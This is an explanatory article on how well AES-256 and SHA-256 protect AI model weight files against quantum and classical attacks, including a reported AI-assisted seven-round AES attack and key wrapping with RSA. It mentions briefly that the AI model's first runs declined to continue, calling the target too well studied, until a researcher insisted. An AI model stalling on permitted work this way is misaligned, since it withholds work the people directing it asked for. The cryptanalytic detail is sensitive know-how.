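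To compare this with an ordinary search, Amy and colleagues count one qubit cycle as one hash computation, again because error correction requires ordinary computing, though they admit that this equivalence is arbitrary. By this measure, the quantum search takes far less computation than 2^256 hashes, but it would still take a single machine about 10^32 years.

Under the 1.8-year limit used for AES-256, or 2^48 cycles, the attacker has to split the search among many machines and loses the quantum advantage. The total rises to about 2^272 for SHA-256 and 2^265 for SHA3-256, both more than the ordinary search. These circuits date from 2016 and could be improved. In the SHA-256 circuit, for example, each layer of T gates waits 530 cycles for its magic states. Several hundred factories would be enough to run a layer every cycle, but they would recover only about 10 of the 16 bits by which the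 quantum search exceeds the ordinary one.

Better error correction hasn't changed the estimates much either. In *Benchmarking the quantum cryptanalysis of symmetric, public-key and hash-based cryptographic schemes*, Gheorghiu and Mosca (2019) considered a newer way of operating on surface-code qubits that makes magic states in about a fifth of the space. They found that it lowers the security of ciphers and hash functions by at most one bit.

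### The estimate from Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners look for a block header whose hash, after two rounds of SHA-256, falls below a target. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (Dallaire-Demers, 2026), which the company BTQ Technologies funded, presents a reversible circuit for this double hash with 833 logical qubits and 304,128 T gates. Each Grover iteration runs the circuit forwards and backwards. Including the comparison and reflection, an iteration takes about 612,000 T gates, more than 99% of them for the hashing.

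An attacker would need about 10^69.5 machines, with 10^75.6 physical qubits in total, to have a 50% chance of matching one complete 256-bit hash within ten minutes. The ten-minute limit comes from Bitcoin, which produces a new block about that often. Someone tampering with a weights file could wait ten years, which would reduce the number of machines by a factor of almost 300 billion, to about 10^58, or nearly ten for every atom in the Sun.

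Mining is easier because a miner needs only a partial match. At the difficulty of January 2025, a valid hash had to begin with about 79 zero bits. Dallaire-Demers estimates that finding one would take 10^23 qubits drawing 10^25 watts. A partial match helps a forger only if the user compares just part of the fingerprint. Some people check only the first eight characters, or 32 bits, which an ordinary computer can match in minutes.

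### Finding collisions on ordinary computers

A collision in SHA-256 becomes likely after about 2^128 hashes, because q hashes form about q²/2 pairs. Cryptographers call this the birthday cost.

Storing every hash to look for duplicates would take an impossible amount of memory, but a method that van Oorschot and Wiener published in 1994 needs very little. Each processor starts a chain by hashing a random starting value, then hashes each result until it reaches a hash that begins with an agreed number of zeros. It reports only this last hash, the starting value and the number of steps. If two chains reach the same hash, they are identical from then on and end at the same reported hash. The attacker then reruns those two chains to find the different inputs where they merged.

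The supplier with two models can adapt this method. At each step, one bit of the latest hash selects the harmless or the harmful model, and the other bits fill in the free weights at the end of the file. About half of all collisions will then pair a harmless file with a harmful one.

Unlike a Grover search, this search loses no efficiency when the attacker divides it among processors, but it still requires about 2^128 hashes in total. At the Bitcoin network's rate of 2^69 hashes per second, that would take 18 billion years.

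### The Brassard–Høyer–Tapp algorithm

Brassard, Høyer and Tapp (1997), in *Quantum Algorithm for the Collision Problem*, combined a table of hashes with Grover's algorithm. Their method has three main steps:

1. Hash k different inputs, store each input with its hash, and sort the table by hash.
2. Check the table for a collision, which is unlikely at this stage.
3. Use Grover's algorithm to find another input whose hash is already in the table.

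A larger table takes longer to build but gives the search more targets. With k entries in the table, the search needs about √(2^256/k) iterations, so the total work is lowest with about 2^85.3 entries and 2^85.3 iterations. This is far below 2^128 and is the source of the common claim that quantum computers reduce collision resistance from half the hash's length in bits to a third.

During the search, the candidate input is in superposition, so the machine has to look up many table entries at once. Its memory must be readable in superposition, although the contents can be ordinary data. Brassard and colleagues called quantum memory "a rather scarce resource", but pointed out that the machine only needs to read the table, and that read-only memory might be easier to build than memory the machine can also write to. At 64 bytes per entry, the table for SHA-256 would occupy about 3 × 10^27 bytes,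 or three quadrillion one-terabyte drives.

### What a table lookup costs

The claimed speedup depends on a quantum computer being able to read any entry of an enormous table in one step. Researchers often state this assumption openly. *A Tight Quantum Algorithm for Multiple Collision Search* (2025) counts each memory access as one step, even when the table is exponentially large, and calls this "a very powerful model".

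Bernstein (2009) argued in *Cost analysis of hash collisions* that the assumption is unrealistic. Without special memory, the machine does the lookup with ordinary quantum gates, and the circuit has to involve every entry because the result depends on the whole table. Each of the 2^85.3 iterations would then take at least 2^85.3 operations. Even with special memory, a signal has to travel across the hardware. On a flat chip with M entries, the distance grows with √M, so each lookup would take about 2^42.7 steps. The search would then take 2^128 steps, the same as an ordinary collision search on a single processor.

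His main argument holds even if lookups take no time. A fair comparison gives the ordinary attacker as much hardware as the quantum one. With 2^85.3 processors, van Oorschot and Wiener's method would finish in the time it takes to compute 2^42.7 hashes. To match the quantum attacker's time of 2^85.3, it needs only 2^42.7 processors. *How significant are the known collision and element distinctness quantum algorithms?* had already found that the memory in Brassard and colleagues' algorithm gives no greater advantage than using the same amount of hardware to run ordinary Grover searches in parallel.

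This comparison treats a memory cell as about as expensive as a processor. Memory is cheaper than that, which is the best objection to Bernstein's argument. But for the quantum attack to win, about seven trillion table entries (2^42.7), all readable in superposition, would have to cost less than one ordinary processor that computes hashes, which seems very unlikely. *Thermodynamic Analysis of Classical and Quantum Search Algorithms* (2017) also found no quantum advantage in energy, memory or time, even under optimistic assumptions about the hardware.

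### A collision search with little quantum memory

Chailloux, Naya-Plasencia and Schrottenloher (2017), in *An Efficient Quantum Collision Search Algorithm and Implications on Symmetric Cryptography*, agreed that the earlier speedup was "illusory" and designed an algorithm that keeps its table in ordinary memory. For SHA-256, it needs a table of about 2^51 entries and a few hundred logical qubits, or a small multiple of that, and takes time of about 2^102.

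The algorithm considers only inputs whose hashes begin with about 102 zeros. Finding one takes a Grover search of about 2^51 iterations, so filling a table with about 2^51 of them takes about 2^102. The algorithm then searches for another such input whose hash matches an entry. Because all these hashes share their first 102 bits, a match is much more likely, and the search needs only about 2^51 iterations. In each iteration, the machine prepares a superposition of inputs with the right zeros and compares it with the table entries one by one. Each of these tasks takes about 2^51 steps, so this second search also takes about 2^102 steps in total.

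Some quantum-readable memory would help, but not much. *Does quantum lattice sieving require quantum RAM?* (2024) calculates that 2^γ cells of it would make the algorithm 2^(γ/5) times faster, so a trillion cells would make it about 256 times faster.

In *Quantum algorithms to find collisions* (2017), on the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein replied that this algorithm also performs worse than ordinary processors. Chailloux and colleagues had claimed that a parallel version, with about 2^51 quantum processors, has a lower product of time and space than the best ordinary method, even counting ordinary memory. Bernstein found that they had apparently left out the memory for the algorithm's lookup table, which is larger than all the quantum processors together. The comparison below includes that memory but ignores the overhead of quantum operations.

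| Collision search for a 256-bit hash | Processors or memory entries | Time in hashes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors | 2^42.7 | 2^85.3 | 2^128 |
| Ordinary processors | 2^64 | 2^64 | 2^128 |
| Brassard and colleagues, free lookups | 2^85.3 | 2^85.3 | 2^170.7 |
| Chailloux and colleagues, one machine | 2^51.2 | 2^102.4 | 2^153.6 |
| Chailloux and colleagues, 2^51.2 machines | 2^61.4 | 2^71.7 | 2^133.1 |

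The price of memory matters more here, because the algorithm uses ordinary storage. An ordinary attacker would need about 50 million processors to match the speed of the single-machine version, so the quantum attack is cheaper if 50 million table entries cost less than one processor. Those entries take up about 3 gigabytes, so the condition isn't absurd. The real obstacle is time, because a single machine would take about 200 quadrillion years even at an optimistic one step per microsecond. Adding machines shortens the attack but reduces its advantage over the ordinary method, and with 2^64 processors each, the two take equally long.

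Nobody has proved that a better algorithm is impossible. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Collision Finding and Element Distinctness* (Magniez and Zur, 2026) proves a limit for algorithms that treat all hash values alike. For these algorithms, the square of the number of queries, multiplied by the memory, must be at least on the order of N log N, where N is the number of possible hashes. Ignoring constant factors, such an algorithm with a trillion qubits of memory needs about 2^112 queries to find a collision in SHA-256. The limit applies to the algorithm by Brassard and colleagues, but apparently not to the one by Chailloux and colleagues, which favours hashes that begin with zeros.

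Researchers also disagree about what to recommend. Magniez and Zur write that hash functions need larger parameters to resist quantum attacks, while Kudelski Security wrote in *Defeating Quantum Algorithms with Hash Functions* (2017) that a quantum computer won't help with collisions at all. NIST sided with Bernstein in its 2016 call for post-quantum methods, which estimated that finding a SHA3-256 collision takes 2^146 ordinary gates and listed no quantum speedup. The disagreement makes little difference for a weights file, because even the attack with the lowest figure, 2^85, requires three quadrillion terabytes of quantum-readable memory. A developer who wants a larger security margin can also publish a SHA-512 fingerprint.

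### Authentication codes and derived keys

A message authentication code is a short tag computed from a file and a secret key, often with a hash function such as SHA-256. Someone who alters the file can't compute the new tag without the key. A collision search doesn't help much, because the attacker can't compute tags to compare. The remaining generic attack is a key search, which takes as many Grover iterations as a search for an AES key of the same length.

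Key derivation uses a hash to turn one secret into several keys, perhaps one for each file. An attacker who learns one key would have to search for the secret to compute the others. This protects a random 256-bit secret well, but a hash can't strengthen a weak one. If a developer derives the keys from a password with only 2^40 possible values, an ordinary computer can try them all.

### Hash-based signatures

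A signature scheme can also rely on a hash function alone. In the simplest version, the signer generates 256 pairs of random values as the private key and publishes the hashes of all 512 values as the public key. To sign a file, the signer computes its 256-bit fingerprint and reveals one value from each pair, the first if the corresponding bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can hash the revealed values and compare the results with the public key. To sign a different fingerprint, a forger would need some of the values the signer kept secret, and would have to find preimages of their hashes.

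Each of these private keys is safe for only one signature, since a second would reveal more of the values. Practical schemes such as SPHINCS combine many one-time keys under a single short public key. This gives a forger many hashes to attack at once, but the gain is limited. The designers of SPHINCS considered a forger with 2^56 targets. According to the cr.yp.to blog, the best known quantum attack on that many targets would need only 2^100 queries, but it would still take 2^128 in combined hardware and time.

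Hash-based signatures are a conservative choice because other signature schemes also sign a hash of the file. Electric Coin Company's *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions* argues that anyone able to break a hash-based signature could therefore break the others. It also rates SPHINCS as safe even if someone learns to find collisions, as long as no one can find preimages. SPHINCS mixes an unpredictable value into the hash when it signs, so a dishonest supplier can't prepare two files with the same hash beforehand.

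### A sound hash under a forged signature

Users often get the fingerprint from the same website as the file, so an attacker who controls the site can replace both. Developers prevent this by signing the fingerprint. But if they sign it with RSA or an elliptic curve, an attacker with a large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to find the private key.

The attacker then hashes the tampered file and signs the result. The fingerprint matches the file and the signature is valid, so every check succeeds. The attack needs no collision or second preimage, so a longer hash would not prevent it. Only a user who had already recorded the genuine fingerprint, or who got it through a channel that doesn't depend on the broken signature, would notice that the file had changed.

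## Attacks that might do better than search

The resource estimates given so far for AES assume that the attacker searches for the key. The square-root limit doesn't apply to an attack that exploits the cipher's internal structure, and nobody has proved that AES has no weakness of that kind. Confidence in the cipher comes from about 25 years of cryptanalysts looking for one.

### The best attacks on full AES

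Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger (2011), in *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, showed how to recover a randomly chosen key slightly faster than ordinary search does. They sort the keys into groups whose members differ in a controlled way, so that the attacker can do much of the encryption once for the whole group. The attack still tests every key, but each test takes less computation. For AES-256 the work falls from 2^256 encryptions to about 2^254.4, and for AES-128 from 2^128 to about 2^126.2. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, put the gain of the best attacks of this kind at only about two bits.

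Grover's algorithm would probably gain even less from the trick, because it doesn't try the keys one after another and so can't reuse work from one key on the next.

AES-256 has a weakness in its key schedule, the procedure that derives the round keys from the main key. This procedure mixes the key rather slowly, so a small difference between two main keys can lead to predictable differences between their round keys. In *Related-Key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256*, Biryukov and Khovratovich (2009) showed how to use these differences to recover an AES-256 key with about 2^99.5 encryptions. A participant in the mailing-list thread *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms* recalls an attack that brings AES-256 down to about 2^100, presumably this one.

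The related-key attack on AES-256 works only if the victim encrypts data of the attacker's choice under four different keys and the attacker knows how those keys differ. A developer who takes every key from a sound random number generator never creates such a set of keys. Software that made each file's key by XORing the file's number into a master key would come closer to creating one. This is a good reason to derive keys with a hash function instead. Even with such a set, the attacker would need about 2^99.5 blocks of chosen data.

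### Simon's algorithm

The quantum attacks with the largest speedups against symmetric cryptography use Simon's algorithm, a forerunner of Shor's. It applies to a function f with a hidden shift s, meaning that f(x) = f(x ⊕ s) for every input x (⊕ stands for XOR) and that no other inputs share an output. To find s, an ordinary computer has to find two inputs with the same output, which takes about 2^(n/2) queries for n-bit inputs. Simon's algorithm finds s with a number of queries proportional to n, so for 128-bit inputs it needs a few hundred queries instead of about 2^64.

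Kaplan, Leurent and colleagues (2016), in *Breaking Symmetric Cryptosystems using Quantum Period Finding*, set out the steps:

1. Put n qubits into an equal superposition of all inputs x.
2. Query f once, so that a second register holds f(x) beside each x.
3. Measure the second register. This gives one output value and leaves the first register in a superposition of the two inputs that produce it, z and z ⊕ s.
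4. Apply a Hadamard gate to each qubit of the first register. Every n-bit string y now gets one contribution from z and one from z ⊕ s. The two cancel if an odd number of the 1s in y line up with 1s in s.
5. Measure the first register. The result is a random y from among the strings that didn't cancel.

Each run gives one equation about the bits of s. If s is 101, the possible results are 000, 010, 101 and 111. If the first run gives 010, the middle bit of s must be 0. If the second gives 111, the three bits of s must XOR to 0, so the outer two are equal. Since s isn't 000, it must be 101.

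The simplest cipher that falls to this method is one by Even and Mansour. It takes a public scrambling function P, which contains no key, and adds one secret before it and another after it:

E(x) = P(x ⊕ k₁) ⊕ k₂.

The attacker computes f(x) = E(x) ⊕ P(x), which equals P(x ⊕ k₁) ⊕ P(x) ⊕ k₂. Replacing x with x ⊕ k₁ only swaps the first two terms, so f has the hidden shift k₁. Once Simon's algorithm has found k₁, a single ordinary query gives k₂. Kuwakado and Morii discovered this attack. In practice f also has some accidental collisions, but Kaplan and colleagues proved that these do little harm to the attack unless a second shift works for a large share of the inputs.

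### Forging authentication codes

Kaplan and colleagues then attacked several standard ways of using a block cipher, including some used with AES. One is CBC-MAC, which computes an authentication code by encrypting the first block of a message, XORing the result into the second block, encrypting again, and so on. The attacker picks two different first blocks, a and b, whose encryptions are E(a) and E(b). The code for a two-block message depends only on the second block XORed with the encryption of the first, so changing a to b has the same effect as XORing E(a) ⊕ E(b) into the second block. Simon's algorithm finds that value. The attacker can then ask for the code of a message that begins with a, change the first block to b, and XOR the value into the second block. The same code is valid for this forged message. In *Using Simon's Algorithm to Attack Symmetric-Key Cryptographic Primitives*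 (2016), Santoli and Schaffner found a version that works even if all messages must have the same length.

AES-GCM has a similar problem. Its authentication code multiplies the data by a secret value H, the encryption of a block of zeros. The hidden shift is H times a number the attacker knows, so the attack reveals H. Knowing H lets the attacker forge codes but doesn't reveal the AES key. GCM encrypts in counter mode, and Kaplan and colleagues cite a proof by Anand and colleagues that counter mode stays secure against the same kind of attacker.

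Simon's algorithm also speeds up slide attacks, which work against ciphers whose rounds are all identical. The number of queries drops from about 2^(n/2) to about n, and adding rounds doesn't protect the cipher. AES avoids slide attacks because its key schedule mixes different constants into the round keys.

### Why a stolen file is not enough

All of these attacks depend on superposition queries, in which a device containing the victim's key accepts a superposition of inputs and returns the matching superposition of outputs.

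Grover's algorithm and Simon's algorithm both run AES on a superposition, but in a Grover search the attacker builds the circuit and puts candidate keys into it, so a few known blocks from the stolen file are enough. In Simon's algorithm, the circuit must already contain the correct key, so the attacker has to query a device that holds it, which a thief with only a file can't do. A thief who could also send requests to the developer's encryption server would get ordinary answers, because the server runs on ordinary chips and can't process a superposition.

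Kaplan and colleagues defend the model by arguing that a scheme secure against superposition queries is also secure against any weaker quantum attacker. They also mention one case where such queries might be realistic: the attacker has the encryption device as an obfuscated program. A company that distributed encrypted weights with software that hides the key would create roughly that situation. An attacker could in principle rewrite the program as a quantum circuit and query it in superposition, though extracting the key from the running program would probably be much easier.

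### Simon's algorithm with ordinary data

*Quantum Attacks without Superposition Queries* (2020) shows that in some cases the attacker doesn't need a quantum encrypting device. The attacker collects ordinary plaintexts and ciphertexts, loads them into a quantum state, and reuses that state throughout a Grover search. In each iteration, the attacker guesses part of the secret and uses the idea behind Simon's algorithm to test whether the rest appears as a hidden shift.

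For the Even-Mansour cipher with 128-bit blocks, the attacker asks for the encryption of every block whose last two thirds of bits are zero, which is about 2^42.7 blocks, or 114 terabytes. Grover's algorithm then searches for the last two thirds of k₁, and only the right guess produces a function with a hidden shift. The whole attack takes time of about 2^42.7, far below the 2^64 iterations of a Grover search for k₁ alone. An ordinary attack with the same data takes 2^85.3, so the speedup is again quadratic.

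Bonnetain, Schrottenloher and Sibleyras, in *Beyond quadratic speedups in quantum attacks on symmetric schemes* (2021), found the first attack of this kind that takes less than the square root of the steps a classical attack needs. It targets the 2XOR-Cascade, a construction meant to make an existing cipher more secure. The construction encrypts each block twice, under two keys derived from one main key, and XORs another secret z into the data before each encryption. If the cipher has n-bit blocks and a 2n-bit key, the best classical attack takes about 2^(2.5n) steps. The quantum attack takes about 2^n, which divides the exponent by 2.5.

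The extra gain comes from z. Grover's algorithm searches for the main key in about 2^n iterations. With the right key, the attacker can undo the outer encryption, leaving an Even-Mansour cipher whose hidden shift is z. Finding z multiplies an ordinary attacker's work by 2^(n/2) but adds almost nothing to the quantum attacker's.

AES-256 has the proportions in this example, with 128-bit blocks and a 256-bit key. Wrapping it in the 2XOR-Cascade would raise the best ordinary attack to about 2^320 operations and leave the quantum attack at about 2^128, the same as for AES-256 alone. The construction would add no protection against quantum computers, but it wouldn't make AES-256 weaker. The quantum attack also needs the encryption of essentially every possible block.

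AES looks a little like an Even-Mansour cipher, because it XORs one round key into the data before the first round and another after the last. But anyone can compute P, the middle of an Even-Mansour cipher, while the steps between AES's first and last round keys depend on other round keys, which come from the same main key. For AES-256, any two consecutive round keys are enough to work out all the others. An attacker who guesses enough to compute the middle has therefore guessed the entire key, and no hidden shift is left to find. *Quantum Attacks without Superposition Queries* states more generally that the method can't break a scheme that has no superposition attack.

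### When the average gain is more than quadratic

Other reports of speedups beyond a square root concern keys that have partly leaked. An attacker who measures a chip's power consumption while it encrypts may learn that some keys are more likely than others, and can then try the most likely keys first. According to calculations in recent papers, a quantum computer reduces the average work of this search by more than a square root.

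*Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (Kotukh, 2026) shows that the effect comes from averaging. Suppose the right key is usually around position 2^20 in the attacker's list, but once in every 2^20 cases (about a million) it is around position 2^60. The rare cases raise the ordinary attacker's average to about 2^40 guesses. A quantum search takes about 2^10 steps in the usual case and 2^30 in the rare one, so its average is about 2^11. The exponent of the average therefore falls from 40 to 11, even though each search gains exactly a square root.

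A thief who wants one particular key gets at most a quadratic speedup. If nothing has leaked, all keys are equally likely, and the average speedup is no greater. Kotukh also calculates that with a depth limit of 2^40, even the quadratic speedup for AES-128 lasts only up to about position 2^58.6 in the list, which ordinary computers can already reach or nearly reach.

### Quantum attacks on fewer rounds

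Because full AES resists attack, cryptanalysts study versions with some rounds removed and see how many rounds they can break. The number of rounds left over roughly measures the safety margin. In 2013, Derbez, Fouque and Jean attacked seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 and up to nine of the 14 rounds of AES-256 in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*. Related attacks have since reached ten rounds of AES-256.

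Bonnetain, Naya-Plasencia and Schrottenloher (2019), in *Quantum Security Analysis of AES*, converted the best of these attacks into quantum algorithms. Their best result covered eight rounds of AES-256, while an ordinary attack from 2013 covers nine. An ordinary attack on AES-256 is interesting if it takes fewer than 2^256 steps, but a quantum attack has to compete with Grover's 2^128. The 2013 attack takes about 2^203 steps and needs 2^120 blocks of data. A quantum computer can speed up the searching, but it can't make the victim encrypt the data any faster, and it gains little when filling a large table.

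AES-256 therefore had a larger safety margin against quantum attacks than against ordinary ones. According to Kotukh, the 2019 analysis showed that no structural attack on full AES beats generic search by a meaningful margin. But the analysis surveyed quantum versions of ordinary attacks, so a quantum attack with no ordinary counterpart could still exist.

### Solving AES as a set of equations

Another approach is to write AES as a system of equations in which the unknowns are the bits of the key and of the intermediate results. Chen and Gao (2017), in *Quantum Algorithm for Boolean Equation Solving and Quantum Algebraic Attack on Cryptosystems*, proposed solving this system on a quantum computer. They multiply the equations together in many combinations and treat every product of unknowns as a new unknown. This gives an enormous system of linear equations, and the quantum algorithm HHL can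 handle some systems of that size quickly.

HHL's running time depends on the system's condition number, which measures how much a small error in the equations can grow in the solution. Chen and Gao showed that their attack would be fast if the condition number for AES were small, but they didn't show that it is small.

Ding, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of the Macaulay matrix approach for using the HHL algorithm to solve multivariate polynomial systems*, proved that the condition number grows exponentially with the number of 1s in the solution. A random 256-bit key contains about 128 of them, and the intermediate results add many more. In many cases, and perhaps in all, Grover's algorithm is faster. They also improved the method, but the new version could bring a large gain only when the solution is almost all 0s.

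### Claims that AES is already broken

In October 2024, news outlets reported that Chinese researchers had used a D-Wave quantum computer to break "military-grade" encryption, a phrase that usually refers to AES-256. The underlying paper, *Quantum Annealing Public Key Cryptographic Attack Algorithm Based on D-Wave Advantage* by Wang and colleagues (2024), is about RSA. The team factored a 22-bit number, which an ordinary computer can do instantly by trying every divisor up to 2,048. RSA keys in real use are usually at least 2,048 bits long. Some reports also mentioned attacks on Present, Gift-64 and Rectangle, small ciphers with the same general layout as AES, but nobody recovered an AES key. D-Wave's machine is a quantum annealer, which searches for low-energy states of a physical system and can't run Grover's or Shor's algorithm.

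*Black Box Cryptanalysis of AES128*, a preprint from August 2026, makes the more direct claim that AES-128 "has a high chance of being broken" from a single plaintext and its ciphertext. In its experiments, only 64, 72 or 80 bits of the key were unknown, and the conclusion for all 128 bits is extrapolated from those results. The method repeatedly feeds the output of AES back in as the next key and waits for the sequence to repeat. If the sequence returns to its starting value, the value just before that is a key that encrypts the plaintext to the ciphertext.

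For a random function, though, most sequences never return to their starting value. With 128-bit values, only about one value in 2^64 lies on a loop. According to the preprint, the method uses only inputs and outputs, so it should work on other ciphers too. But no method restricted to inputs and outputs can beat search on a function without special structure. For the claim to be true, AES would need a very unusual loop structure, and experiments with up to 80 unknown bits are weak evidence for that.

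### The seven-round attack of July 2026

The most substantial recent result is an attack on seven rounds of AES-128 that Anthropic published on 28 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the AI model Claude Mythos Preview made the 2013 attack by Derbez and colleagues 200 to 800 times faster.

Both versions are meet-in-the-middle attacks. The attacker has the victim encrypt 256 blocks that differ in one byte, and follows one byte of the result through the middle four rounds, which gives a sequence of 256 bytes. Of the 2^2048 possible sequences, four rounds of AES can produce few enough to list in a table of about 2^88 entries. The attacker then guesses some key bytes in the outer rounds, uses them to undo those rounds, and checks whether the resulting sequence is in the table, which it almost never is if the guess is wrong.

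In the 2013 version, one of the guessed bytes lies just beyond the middle rounds, and the attacker has to try all 256 of its values before each match. The new version removes this guess by using the reciprocal on which the AES substitution table is based. Nasr and Carlini call the resulting relation a Möbius bridge:

g = s² × d⁻¹ ⊕ s.

Here d is a value from the attacker's table, g is the corresponding value calculated from the ciphertexts, and s is an unknown byte. The same s applies to the whole sequence, so it shifts every value by the same amount and multiplies them all by the same factor. Differences between values remove the shift, and ratios of those differences remove the factor. The attacker can therefore compute a fingerprint of the sequence that doesn't depend on s and look it up once instead of 256 times.

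The first version of this fingerprint took so long to compute that it cancelled the gain. Several further optimisations reduced that time. Nasr and Carlini also timed the main steps of both attacks on a real processor, and found that the new attack was about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published. When they gave the older attack the same programming improvements, the new one was about 115 times faster.

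| Attack | Rounds | Data (blocks) | Work (encryptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128, Derbez and colleagues | 7 of 10 | 2^105 | 2^99 |
| AES-128, Nasr and Carlini | 7 of 10 | 2^105 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 |
| AES-128, biclique | 10 of 10 | 2^88 | 2^126.2 |
| AES-256, meet-in-the-middle | 9 of 14 | 2^120 | 2^203 |
| AES-256, biclique | 14 of 14 | 2^40 | 2^254.4 |
| AES-256, four related keys | 14 of 14 | 2^99.5 | 2^99.5 |

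A billion processors that each did one encryption every five nanoseconds would need about 120 years for the new attack's work. The amount of data needed is a far bigger obstacle, and the new attack doesn't reduce it. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), an independent walkthrough of the result, calculates that just transmitting 2^105 blocks at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that, with this much data, the overall complexity has not improved. A variant that uses less data but more memory lowers the largest of the three requirements (data, work and memory) from 2^99 to 2^96.3.

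The victim also has to encrypt blocks that the attacker chose. A one-terabyte weights file contains about 2^36 blocks, and the thief chose none of their contents.

The same trick seems unlikely to work on full AES. It works because only one substitution separates the guessed byte from the middle rounds. Nasr and Carlini explain that every other unknown byte in the attack passes through at least one column-mixing step, which combines it with three others and destroys the simple relation. They conclude that no second byte can be removed this way. An attack on the full cipher would have to get through three more rounds for AES-128, or seven more for AES-256.

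### How far the result has been checked

Nobody can run the complete attack, so Nasr and Carlini tested it in parts. They recovered all eight keys on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key. On real seven-round AES-128 they recovered 50 out of 50 keys, but they used their knowledge of each key to skip building the whole table and finding the right pair of plaintexts, the two steps that are too large to carry out. They also had a computer check a proof that wrong guesses rarely match by accident. The proof covers the full fingerprint, but the attack stores a shortened one, for which they rely on measurements.

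The work hasn't been peer-reviewed, but several of the cryptographers behind the earlier attacks commented on a draft. Bao, Guo and colleagues submitted a similar improvement the day after Anthropic's announcement, in *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (2026). They too use the reciprocal in the substitution table to reduce the time and memory of the 2013 attack, and also say that full AES is not at risk. Their result makes it more plausible that the basic idea is sound.

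### AI-assisted cryptanalysis and confidence in AES

Anthropic describes the discovery as almost entirely autonomous. It cost about $100,000 in computing. The first runs ended with a statement that seven-round AES was too well studied to yield anything, and a researcher had to send several messages instructing the model to continue and not switch to an easier target. The main idea appeared after three more days. Two researchers who were not experts in cryptography then spent nearly a month checking it.

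Cryptographers disagree about how impressive this is. One participant in the mailing-list thread considers the result real but thinks nobody would have published it if a human had found it. That seems harsh, given that Bao and colleagues wrote up a similar improvement. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, calls it a modest constant-factor improvement that is still interesting for its technique. He isn't sure the speedup would survive if someone worked out every detail.

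Green doesn't expect greater machine intelligence alone to break symmetric ciphers. Designers build these ciphers to be messy and hard to untangle, and he hasn't yet seen AI models produce the new kind of insight needed to attack a full cipher. If they ever do, he hopes they will also help people design stronger ciphers.

For the longer term, Anthropic warns against assuming that the models will stop improving. It says that in one year they went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that human experts had missed. Its early results on less-studied ciphers are more striking than the one on AES. The best earlier attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts. The model's attack needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and runs in under an hour. Anthropic is still examining this result, but it gives developers a reason to encrypt weights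 with AES rather than a newer cipher that fewer people have tried to break.

People will probably claim many more attacks on AES, and most of the claims will be hard to check. Green finds that models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real. An attack that can be run is easy to verify, because anyone can create a key and see whether the program recovers it. An attack with 2^89 steps has too many to run, so someone has to check the argument, which takes much longer than generating it.

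Green thinks AI models are more likely to make progress against public-key cryptography, which relies on a few neatly structured mathematical problems that not many people have studied closely. The other attack Anthropic announced in July fits this view. It cut the estimated work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, from 2^64 to 2^38. Anthropic's later theoretical attack on lattice-based cryptography, which The Tech Portal says builds on the July work, also targeted public-key methods.

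## How the key to the weights is itself protected

An AES-256 key is 32 bytes long, and a developer who encrypts a model has to keep the key for as long as anyone needs the weights. If the key is stored unencrypted on the same disk as the weights, anyone who copies the disk can decrypt the model. Developers therefore usually encrypt the key with another key. If the method they use for this second encryption is vulnerable to quantum attack, a thief with a quantum computer can recover the AES key and read the weights, even if AES itself has no weakness.

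### Envelope encryption

Cryptographers call this arrangement envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key encrypts, or "wraps", the data key. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* gives the steps for customers who encrypt their own files:

1. Generate a data key on the machine that holds the weights.
2. Encrypt the weights with the data key, preferably using AES-256.
3. Have a key service encrypt the data key under a wrapping key.
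4. Store the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key.

To load the model, a server sends the wrapped data key to the key service. The service checks that the server has permission, unwraps the data key and returns it. The server then uses the data key to decrypt the weights. The wrapping key never leaves the service, which often keeps it in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them.

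With two keys, the weights never have to pass through the key service. Google Cloud's service accepts at most 64 KiB per request, so encrypting a one-terabyte file directly would take about 15 million requests. A single wrapping key can also protect the data keys of many files, which lets the developer control and log access to all of them in one place.

Google Cloud recommends storing the wrapped data key near the data. Google's *I want to use client-side encryption with a cloud KMS* explains that Tink, the company's encryption library, joins the two. Someone who copies the encrypted weights will therefore often get the wrapped key too. This is safe as long as the wrapping is as strong as the encryption of the weights.

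### One encrypted file, two ways to wrap its key

Suppose a thief copies a disk that holds an AES-256-encrypted weights file and its wrapped data key, but has no access to the key service.

If the service wrapped the data key with AES-256, the thief can search for either the data key or the wrapping key. Either search takes about 2^127.7 Grover iterations, so the copied disk stays unreadable. The wrapping key would be more valuable, since it also opens every other file whose key it wraps.

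Now suppose the service wrapped the same data key under an RSA public key. RSA adds random padding to the data key, treats the result as a large number m, and calculates

c = m^e mod n.

Here c is the wrapped key, n is the product of two secret primes, and e is a fixed exponent. Both n and e are part of the public key, which the owner has no reason to hide, so it is best to assume that the thief has them. The attack then takes four steps:

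1. Factor n with Shor's algorithm.
2. Calculate the private exponent from the two primes.
3. Raise c to that exponent, modulo n, to get m, and remove the padding.
4. Decrypt the weights with the recovered data key.

Only the factoring requires a quantum computer, and the thief never has to attack AES.

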